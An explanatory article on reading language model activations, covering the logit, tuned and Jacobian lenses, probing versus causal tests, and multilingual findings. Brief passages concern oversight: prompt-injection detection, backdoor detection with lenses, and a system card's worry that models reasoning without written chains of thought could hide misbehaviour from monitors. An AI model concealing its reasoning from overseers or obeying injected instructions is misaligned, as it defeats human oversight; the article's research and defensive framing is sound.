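# Finding high-level structure in language model activations, and judging new results

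## What does it mean to find structure in a model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record all of them. Knowing what they mean is harder, because training adjusts the network to improve its predictions and does not specify what any activation should represent. Interpretability research tries to work out what they represent.

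Researchers were looking for structure in activations before today's models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces part of this work to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over several units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most, to the internal states of a small network that processed sentences word by word. Elman was looking for coarse structure, which is a summary of activations by a few directions, clusters, shapes or bands of layers, without a full account of the computation. Researchers now look for such structure in models with billions of parameters. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a small part of Claude's activations works as a shared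 workspace for reasoning. To judge a claim like that, readers need some background on what activations are and what it means to read them.

### One sentence through a model

Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model first splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments in its fixed vocabulary. This sentence probably becomes six tokens, one per word. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model.

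From this point on, each of the six positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, often dozens, and every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The second part, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. At each position, then,

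$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

In the standard design, the residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next. If layer 30 depends on something layer 10 computed, that information has to be in the residual stream at some position between those layers. This is why most methods in this field analyze the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. At the position of "of", "basketball" should get the highest score. The model also makes a prediction at every other position, so at "Jordan" it predicts the token that follows "Jordan".

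Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses this sentence to explain where "basketball" comes from. His explanation appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited to its July paper, and it draws on earlier studies of how models recall facts. He says the process starts at the second token, where attention brings over the information that the previous token was "Michael". This combines with the information that the current token is "Jordan". The MLPs act roughly like a database, and the combination is the key that retrieves "basketball", along with "Chicago" and other facts about Jordan.

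All of this happens at the "Jordan" position, where "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. The words "plays the sport of" come later, and information only flows forward, so nothing at "Jordan" can depend on them. The model retrieves several facts about Jordan before the prompt indicates which one is relevant. Four tokens later, attention at "of" selects the sport.

### Directions, and two hypotheses about them

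To say that "basketball" is present in a list of several thousand numbers, one needs a way of reading it out. The usual way is a direction: a vector $d$ of the same length as the activation, along which some property is thought to vary. The reading is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$d \cdot x = d_1x_1 + d_2x_2 + \dots + d_nx_n.$$

In an example with three numbers instead of thousands, reading the activation (2, −1, 0.5) along the direction $d$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4. A large positive result means the activation points strongly the same way as $d$. Zero means the two are at right angles, so the activation has no component along $d$.

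The unembedding already works like this. Each of its rows is a direction, and a token's score is the dot product of that row with the final vector. (The logit lens, the oldest of the vocabulary readouts, applies the same rows to earlier layers.) But the unembedding only establishes that directions matter at the very end. That they matter in the middle, and for concepts as well as for tokens, is a further claim, the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a compact version. A hidden state $h$ encodes a set of concepts, each concept has its own vector $c_i$, and the state is their sum:

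$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n.$$

Nanda explains why a trained network might organise itself this way by comparing it to good software design. Many circuits might use the information that a person is associated with basketball, and many others might produce it, each for different players. One shared direction lets all of them read and write it in the same place. But Nanda points out that if only one circuit produces a piece of information and only one other uses it, the two can pass it along in a format that no other circuit uses. A search for shared directions would then miss it.

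A sum of concept vectors also doesn't record their order. Zhang and McCoy give the example of a network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. If its hidden state were simply the sum of the vectors for "2", "1" and "7", it would be the same as the state for 2, 7, 1, and the network could not reverse both correctly. One can save the hypothesis by treating "2 in first place" as a concept of its own. This works for short number sequences, but language would need a separate concept for every word in every grammatical slot, which is too many to be practical.

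Their alternative is to multiply the vector for each item of content (a filler, such as "chef") by the vector for its place in the structure (a role, such as "subject"), then add up the products. The sum is the hidden state, up to a linear transformation. "The chef will see the linguist" and "the linguist will see the chef" then get different hidden states, although they contain the same words. In small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences, Zhang and McCoy replaced the real hidden state with one built by this formula, and the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For three language models, the formula captured over 60% of the variance on sentences built from a single template. That is a decent fit, but it leaves much of the variance unexplained, even though the sentences were very simple.

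Zhang and McCoy derived linear classifiers from their formula that did about as well as classifiers trained in the ordinary way. So a linear readout can succeed even when the activation is a more structured code than a plain sum of concepts. Evidence about which concepts a model encodes therefore often leaves open what geometry it uses to encode them.

A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents concepts as directions that overlap slightly. The overlap can be small because two random directions in a space that size are nearly perpendicular. Their dot product is typically around 0.016, where 1 would mean identical.

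Concepts with overlapping directions can interfere with each other. Suppose three concepts lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, taking the dot product with each direction gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative readings gives exactly the right answer. If two concepts are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right two but at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two cognitive neuroscientists who also comment on the Anthropic paper, write that sparse concepts can share dimensions "without interference". That can be true with a clever enough decoder, but a plain dot product picks up a little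 of everything else that is active.

If superposition is right, it would also explain why the individual numbers in an activation are so hard to interpret, since each helps represent many concepts. Sparse autoencoders, networks that try to recover a long list of concepts from a short vector, are based on this assumption. A good deal of successful work supports both hypotheses, but they remain unproven, and a method based on them will tend to return directions whether or not the model uses them.

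### Variables and computations

Suppose someone shows that from a certain layer onwards the activation at "Jordan" contains "basketball" and "Chicago". This coarse description gives the values of some variables at one point in the computation, a bit like pausing a program and printing its memory. A circuit-level description covers how the values got there and what happens to them next: which attention components moved "Michael" to the "Jordan" position, which MLP units looked up the sport and city, and which components carried the sport, but not the city, to "of". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.

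Coarse descriptions take less work to produce, and for some purposes they are enough. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is representing "this is a test" may not care how the model computed it. But the auditor can't be sure that the description is complete, because it includes only the variables the method was able to name.

Nanda gives a general argument that such variables must exist. The natural way to work out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down is to compute 7 first, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model uses this method, it seems that the 7 must be in the residual stream somewhere between the layers that compute it and the layers that use it. The claim that the 7 is a direction also depends on the linear representation hypothesis, and the claim that 7 has the same direction in other problems needs a further assumption.

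### Decodable or causally used

Two questions about any finding of structure in activations are easy to confuse. The first is whether the information is decodable, meaning that an outside classifier can recover it from the activations. The second is whether the model causally uses it, meaning that altering it inside the model changes later computation or output as predicted.

"Chicago" shows the difference between information that is present in the activations and information that the model uses. If Nanda's account is right, a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) should be able to find "Chicago" at the "Jordan" position. Yet it contributes little or nothing to the answer "basketball". In a sentence about the city Jordan played for, "Chicago" would be the answer. A claim that the model uses some information therefore needs to specify what the model uses it for, and a finding about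 one prompt may not hold for another.

Decodability alone is an easy standard to meet, because activations are computed from the text. A powerful enough classifier could recover "Michael Jordan" from them and supply his sport from its own training, even if the model had never retrieved the sport. Barez and colleagues say that research from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but warn that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from its presence alone.

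To test whether the model uses a structure, researchers change the activation while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to it. Ablation removes a direction or a component from it. Patching replaces part of it with the corresponding part from another input. For example, one could run "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", save the vector at "Woods" from a middle layer, and put it in place of the vector at "Jordan". If the answer changes to "golf", something in that vector carried the sport. If the answer doesn't change, the reason may only be that attention moved the sport to a later position before the patched layer.

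The result of an intervention also depends on how accurately the researcher has estimated the concept's direction. Suppose the true direction is $d$ and the estimate has a dot product of 0.8 with it, where both are unit vectors. Ablating the estimate leaves 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the concept's component along $d$. Steering with the estimate adds the concept at 0.8 of the intended strength, but also adds 0.6 of that strength in an orthogonal direction, which may have its own effects. Nanda expects such errors to distort causal interventions more than observations. An ablation that doesn't change the model's behavior is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

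### Reasoning that stays in the activations

Until recently, an easier way to follow a model's reasoning was to read it. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much in a single step of computation, so on hard problems it writes down intermediate results and takes them back in as input. Developers use this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, to check what a model is doing. This works best when the model cannot do the task without writing.

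That condition is weakening. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models do more reasoning without writing it out, and that recent frontier models increasingly chain several facts together in one pass through their layers. It also notes that standard models still have to put their reasoning into words on complex tasks.

Smaller models do much worse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to eight billion parameters on a puzzle of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about someone's birth year. No model reliably beat guessing, which is right 33.3% of the time, though the largest transformers reached about 50% in the easiest condition. When the answer took one step instead of two, every model scored above 99%. According to the paper, larger models with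 more training may well do better. If so, a method tested only on small open models may have few intermediate steps to find.

Frontier models have abruptly become better at working without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that with written reasoning switched off, Astra can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks require an immediate numeric answer, so the model can't reason in its output instead. The card also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can do this way may be about ten times longer than before, measured by how long they take people. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to users, but it considers the ability a problem for oversight because it lets a model carry out more complex misbehaviour without writing any of it down. It is investigating other approaches to oversight,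 including monitoring the activations directly.

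## What does the logit lens show, and where does it fail?

Since the residual stream has the same length at every layer, a researcher can take an activation from the middle of the model and decode it as if it were the final one. This is the logit lens. ("Logit" is the usual name for a token's raw score, and a lens is any method that turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens.) For an activation $h$,

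$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)).$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that they add up to 1.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding are cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1) and car = (−1, 1). If we leave out the normalisation, the activation $h$ = (2, 1) gives "cat" a score of 2, "dog" a score of 1 and "car" a score of −2 + 1 = −1. Raising *e* to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The lens's top token for this activation is therefore "cat", followed by "dog".

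In the real model, later layers keep adding to $h$ before the model produces its output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. So 0.71 is the probability the model would give "cat" if the remaining layers did nothing. Since those layers actually add a lot, it isn't obvious that this probability should tell us anything.

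### GPT-2 in 2020

nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, where it was quite informative about GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer version on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the lens's top token at every second layer. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave tokens of roughly the right part of speech or register, then better guesses, which often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive", which is correct. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at some layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma. The real text has "billion".

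The lens almost never showed the token the model had just read. The input seemed to vanish after a single layer, though nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from early layers that looked like the input to late layers that looked like the output. Readers suggested checking the input token's rank at each layer. It often stayed among the top few thousand of about 50,000 tokens, which made the disappearance look less abrupt.

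The logit lens shows when information takes the form of an output token, which may be well after the model has computed it. In one of the examples, the prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", so the second "plasma" was easy to predict, yet the lens ranked it low until the very last layers. Perhaps attention retrieved the word late, or perhaps the model had it earlier in a form the lens could not decode.

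### Why middle layers are readable at all

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, notes that the logit lens assumes a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. The method can fail when this assumption is false. Suppose that in the example above, an early layer stores its two numbers in the opposite order and a later layer swaps them back. The final prediction is the same, but the early activation is now (1, 2), which gives "cat" 1, "dog" 2 and "car" 1, so the lens's top word is "dog".

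nostalgebraist gave two reasons why training might favour models that meet this assumption. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so keeping the same coordinates takes no effort, while switching to new ones has to be learned. And developers usually train these models with a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Ten changes of size 1 cost 10 in squares, but one change of size 10 costs 100.

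Belrose and colleagues later found more direct support for gradual refinement. In Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, every layer's addition pointed in a direction that reduces prediction error at least 95% of the time, though the alignment was slight (a cosine of at most 0.05). Deleting any single layer except the first barely hurt the model's predictions. These results don't guarantee that the layers use the same coordinates, and other models soon proved much harder to read than GPT-2.

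### Unreliable, biased and drifting

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tried a variant that runs the model's last layer before decoding. This helped only partly, and Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters. On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read, which is the opposite of the GPT-2 result. The lens therefore may not return the same kind of information across models, or even across layers.

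Even plausible readings can be systematically biased towards certain tokens. Suppose that, across a large body of text, the lens gives "the" an average probability of 1% at some layer, while the model's final average is 5%. You could then expect the reading to rise, whatever the sentence. A rational forecaster's estimates shouldn't move in a direction that others can predict, so it would be a mistake to treat such readings as the model's developing prediction of the next word. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average distribution over tokens with the model's final one using KL divergence, which measures in bits how far apart two probability distributions are. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

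They trace part of the trouble to representational drift, where the model represents the same features differently at different layers. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the rest. Even with those two removed, the correlations among the remaining coordinates change steadily with depth, and in many models they change sharply at the end. The swapped coordinates in the cat-and-dog example are an extreme case of this drift.

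The logit lens still gives unreadable results in the early layers of newer models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a question that the model answers in several steps. In the first 58% of the layers, the lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, restricts its logit lens analysis to the last ten layers for much the same reason. It treats the readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what the model causally uses.

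The logit lens is also limited by the vocabulary, even in layers where its readings look sensible. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that on the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20 points above "insect". The insect and software meanings of "bug" share one row of the unembedding, so the word's score doesn't show which meaning produced it. He and colleagues split that row into component directions and found that the leading contributions on this prompt came from directions related to software defects.

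### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed to correct the drift by learning a translation for each layer $\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens}_\ell(h) = \text{logit lens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average. A matrix plus a constant vector is called an affine map. In the example with swapped coordinates, the right $A_\ell$ would swap them back, so (1, 2) would become (2, 1) and the decoded word would change from "dog" to "cat".

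Researchers fit these maps by freezing the model and minimising the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. They use the model's own prediction as the target because training on the actual next word would reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. Training starts from the identity map, which is the plain logit lens, and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training all the layers takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

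On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and had much less bias. It also gave usable readings on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with modestly worse predictions, which suggests that the drift between layers is mostly gradual.

An early application of the tuned lens showed little advantage over a simpler method. Belrose and colleagues recorded how the lens's predictions changed across layers and used these records to detect prompt injections, which are pieces of inserted text that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. A simple measure of how unusual the activation was at a single middle layer did about as well on those five, and was clearly worse on only one of the nine.

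A trained map might rely on features that predict the output well but that the model itself doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test for this. They searched for the direction whose removal changes the tuned lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the activation's component along it to its average over the dataset. They then removed the same directions from the model's own activations and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two rankings of influence had a correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model.

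This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses to predict the next token. It does not show whether the words the lens displays at a given layer describe what the model has computed by that layer.

### Skipping to the answer

In the earlier example, (3 + 4) × 2, a researcher would like the lens to show "7" at the layer where the residual stream holds the 7. But the tuned lens is trained only to show the final answer, "14", and if the activation contains enough information to predict that answer, the map will learn to use it.

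Gurnee and colleagues report that this happens. On their multi-step question, the logit lens showed "Mars" and then the answer, "red", in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model. They suspect that the tuned lens detects early what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. A question whose answer was a less common colour would be a useful check, since the model could also have really worked out "red" that early.

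Gurnee and colleagues also compared the two lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens did, and almost none in two of the sets. In those two, the next token at the position under study was a full stop or a line break, so a method that predicts the next token would show little else. They also examined why the tuned lens scores so well in early layers. In the first third of the model, its matrix barely changes the activation, and without the constant $b_\ell$ its readings are nearly identical to those of the logit lens. The improvement there comes from the constant, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on what the activation contains.

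Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), explains the difference in terms of correlation. A fitted map answers the question of what the model will probably have in mind at the end, given that it has basketball in mind now, so it picks up the results of computation that hasn't happened yet. This is the main argument for the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues propose as a replacement. They therefore have a stake in the comparison, but other groups have also found the tuned lens disappointing for purposes other than prediction:

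- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose the best layer of Gemma-2-2B for steering. The logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, in four of five families of tasks, and the tuned lens in one. For analogies, the tuned lens was three layers off, and steering there had 8% of the best layer's effect.
- *LatentLens* (2026) applied both to the activations that vision-language models compute for parts of an image. The tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of them interpretable in one pair of language and vision models, and did worse than the logit lens in the other three.

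The tuned lens is still the best of the three for its original purpose. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, it came closest to the model's final distribution at every depth, so it is probably the one to use for finding out how early a model's next-word prediction settles. They found the plain logit lens "quite useful in practice" for reading intermediate steps, mainly in later layers.

### Do multilingual models pass through English?

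*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known finding from the plain logit lens. It studied Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left its translation blank. The model correctly answered 花, but in the middle layers the logit lens showed "flower", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. A tuned lens would have been the wrong tool here because its training pushes every layer's reading towards 花, which would have "optimized away" the English word.

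The test used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, and tracked the probability of both versions through the layers. On the translation task in the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens's distribution was close to uniform over the whole vocabulary up to layer 40. The English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten layers. Tests with German, French and Russian gave similar results. When the model only had to repeat a word, the pattern was weaker, and the correct Chinese word became more probable alongside the English one.

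The logit lens shows only the part of an activation that affects the token scores, so Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama-2 thinks in English and translates at the end. Suppose the activation (2, 1) had a third number, and every token vector had a zero in that place. Then (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) would get the same scores, at least before normalisation, but later layers could still use the 5. Wendler and colleagues found that the activations aligned only weakly with token vectors in general throughout the English stage, and that the alignment rose only when Chinese took over. The lens therefore missed most of what the activations contained in those English-stage layers. They suggest that the model works with concepts that belong to no language but lie somewhat closer to English words than to words in other languages. The softmax would exaggerate this difference. If a concept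 scores 12 with "flower" and 10 with 花, and no other token comes close, the lens shows 88% English.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combined the logit lens with patching and found evidence that the English stage is more than a quirk of the lens. When the target language was Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose from 0.01 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target language was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 24 and reached 0.97 at layer 33. The layers where patching began to have an effect mostly matched the layers where these probabilities changed. The paper's interpretation is that the middle layers default to English and the Latin alphabet before the model commits to the language it will write in.

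Training seems to affect how early the shift to English comes. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens and found that the shift came earlier in Qwen-3 than in two models adapted to Japanese. This evidence is only suggestive, because the method could not tell Japanese tokens from Chinese ones.

Researchers still dispute what the English tokens mean. Gurnee and colleagues also saw English words in the middle layers on a Chinese prompt, and took them as evidence that the model computes in English. Nanda thinks that is probably right as a default, but worries that English tokens may rank highest partly because their unembedding vectors are longer. He and colleagues found a more serious problem with lenses fitted to a sample of text, which is that the top token can depend on the sample's language. They applied two Jacobian lenses, one fitted to English text and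 one to Chinese, to the same activation in Qwen3.5-9B, on a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. The English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦 ("London" in Chinese). On Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while lenses fitted to different samples of the same language did so on at most 10%.

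The plain logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this doesn't undermine the measurements in Wendler et al. It does show that the language of the top token is weak evidence about the language of the computation. He et al. also broke the scores down into contributions from directions that several tokens share. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token, the same direction still contributed most to both readings in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. In one of these cases, the top tokens were "London" and 伦敦, which look more like two names for one concept than a word and its translation.

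## How does the Jacobian lens read earlier layers?

The logit lens decodes an activation as if the remaining layers did nothing, and the tuned lens is trained to predict what those layers will produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change to the activation would change the model's output, on average, across a lot of text. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find words the model is in a position to output, whether or not it outputs them in the current sentence.

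The Jacobian of a function that turns one list of numbers into another is a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The layers after layer $\ell$ are such a function, since they turn the activation at layer $\ell$ into a final activation.

In the earlier example, activations had two numbers, and the rows of the unembedding were cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1) and car = (−1, 1). Suppose the later layers swap the two numbers. The first output then equals the second input and the second output equals the first input, so the Jacobian is

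$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit lens decodes the activation $h$ = (2, 1) directly and ranks "cat" first. The Jacobian lens first multiplies $h$ by $J$, which gives (1, 2). Decoding (1, 2) gives scores of 1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "car", so the top token is "dog", which is what the model will predict after the swap.

In a real model the slopes differ from prompt to prompt, and attention carries the effect of a change at position $t$ to later positions $t'$. The J-lens averages over all of this:

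$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t' \geq t} D_p(t, t').$$

Here $D_p(t, t')$ is the Jacobian, on prompt $p$, of the final activation at $t'$ with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum. By default, the average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the reading is

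$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, then $J_\ell h_\ell = h_\ell$ and this is the logit lens.

The readout is an approximation even before the averaging. The slopes describe small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole activation by them, which is exact only if the later layers are linear.

### What the average keeps

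A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how the model is using that concept in the prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computed a variant of the Jacobian for single inputs, and many of the directions with the largest effects decoded to concepts related to the most likely output token. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Chicago" direction has little effect on the answer, so that prompt's Jacobian would give it little weight. In other prompts the same direction makes the model more likely to say "Chicago", and averaging the Jacobian over many prompts captures this effect.

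Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what survives the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect of a small nudge along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). If a nudge changes the final activation by (1, 0) in each of two contexts, the average effect has length 1. If the second change is (0, 1) instead, the average is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71. If it is (−1, 0), the effects cancel and the lens shows nothing, even though the direction matters in both contexts. A concept that the model uses differently each time can therefore be missing from the J-lens.

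Averaging over later positions lets the lens detect information that the model stores for later use, such as "basketball" at the token "Jordan". According to Ostrow and colleagues, this part of the average also favours information that stays roughly constant from token to token, such as a document's topic, over information that changes quickly, such as part of speech.

Gurnee and colleagues tried versions of the lens that used only the same position or only later ones, and report that the variants performed fairly similarly. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how much the later positions contribute in Qwen3-8B, an open model. They used prompts with a known intermediate concept and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the concept was among the lens's top ten tokens.

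| Slopes in the average | All six prompt sets | Multi-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same and later positions (standard) | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 13.28 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 16.75 |
| The 20% of position pairs with the largest slopes | 22.14 | 16.35 |

Including later positions raises the overall score by about 10%, so most of what the J-lens finds on this model doesn't depend on them. They matter more for multi-step questions, where the lens built from later positions alone did slightly better than the standard one. The last row suggests that most position pairs add noise, but keeping only the top 1% of pairs lowered the overall score to 16.45.

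### Why a derivative instead of a regression?

It would be simpler to record many activations at layer $\ell$, record the final activations that follow, and fit a matrix that predicts one from the other. Under certain conditions this gives exactly the same matrix. Yan and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein: if $h$ has a Gaussian distribution and the output is a smooth function $f$ of $h$ (with some mild limits on its growth), then

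$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary least-squares slope. They conclude that the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of future outputs. If that fully described the J-lens, we would expect it to jump ahead to the answer much as the tuned lens does.

Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. For example, suppose one number $x$ in the activation is 1 when the text is about Michael Jordan and 0 otherwise, and a later layer writes "basketball" whenever $x$ is above 0.5. At 0 and at 1, a tiny change to $x$ doesn't affect the output, so the average derivative is 0. A regression through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1, and a lens built from it would show "basketball" before the later layer has written it. The derivative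 avoids this mistake but misses that the output depends on $x$.

The two methods also differ because the output depends on more than one position. Suppose two positions both carry "basketball", but the model uses only the second. In a regression, the first position would still predict the answer. The derivative with respect to the first position would be zero, because it holds the second fixed. Gurnee and colleagues note that real models violate Stein's conditions in both ways.

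*How to track your tangent space* (2026) found a further difference. It treats a model's activations as lying near a curved surface, and splits the slopes into those along the surface and those at right angles to it. Its hypothesis was that the slopes along the surface would dominate the J-lens, but much of the lens's explanatory power came from those at right angles. A regression can learn only from differences between activations that occur, while the J-lens seems to get much of its information from how the model would respond to changes that rarely or never occur. This is a bit surprising, and it makes it harder to say exactly what a reading means.

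### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, a direction at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token. In the example, the vectors are cat = (0, 1), dog = (1, 0) and car = (1, −1). A token's score is the dot product of its vector with $h$ = (2, 1), which gives 1 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for car.

"Car" ties with "cat" here only because its vector overlaps with the one for "dog". The activation is exactly 2 × dog + 1 × cat, with no "car" in it. To remove such duplicates, Gurnee and colleagues search for a sparse non-negative combination, which is a sum of a few J-lens vectors with positive weights that comes as close as possible to the activation. The limit on the number of vectors is needed because there are more tokens than dimensions, so without it many different combinations would give the same activation. They usually allow at most 25 vectors,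 roughly the number they found to be meaningfully active at once.

The J-space is the set of all points that one can write in this way with at most $k$ vectors. With $k = 1$, the J-space in the example consists of three rays from the origin, one along each vector. The point on these rays nearest to the activation (2, 1) is (2, 0), on the "dog" ray. So (2, 0) is the activation's J-space component, and (0, 1) is the remainder. The J-space isn't a linear subspace, because it contains both (2, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum.

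In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of activations at any layer. It could still be important, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can have a large and consistent effect on the output even when activations vary very little along it.

Researchers can also use J-lens vectors to replace one concept with another. Put the vectors for the two tokens side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute $c = V^{+}h$, the two weights that best describe the activation in terms of those vectors. ($V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which corrects for any overlap between them.) Then exchange the two weights to get $c'$ and set

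$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(c' - c).$$

Swapping "cat" and "dog" changes their weights from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1, so the activation (2, 1) becomes (1, 2). If the activation had a third number that neither vector involved, the swap would not change that number. Gurnee and colleagues use this swap in many of their experiments on the proposed workspace, for example to change the sport that Claude reports thinking of from soccer to rugby.

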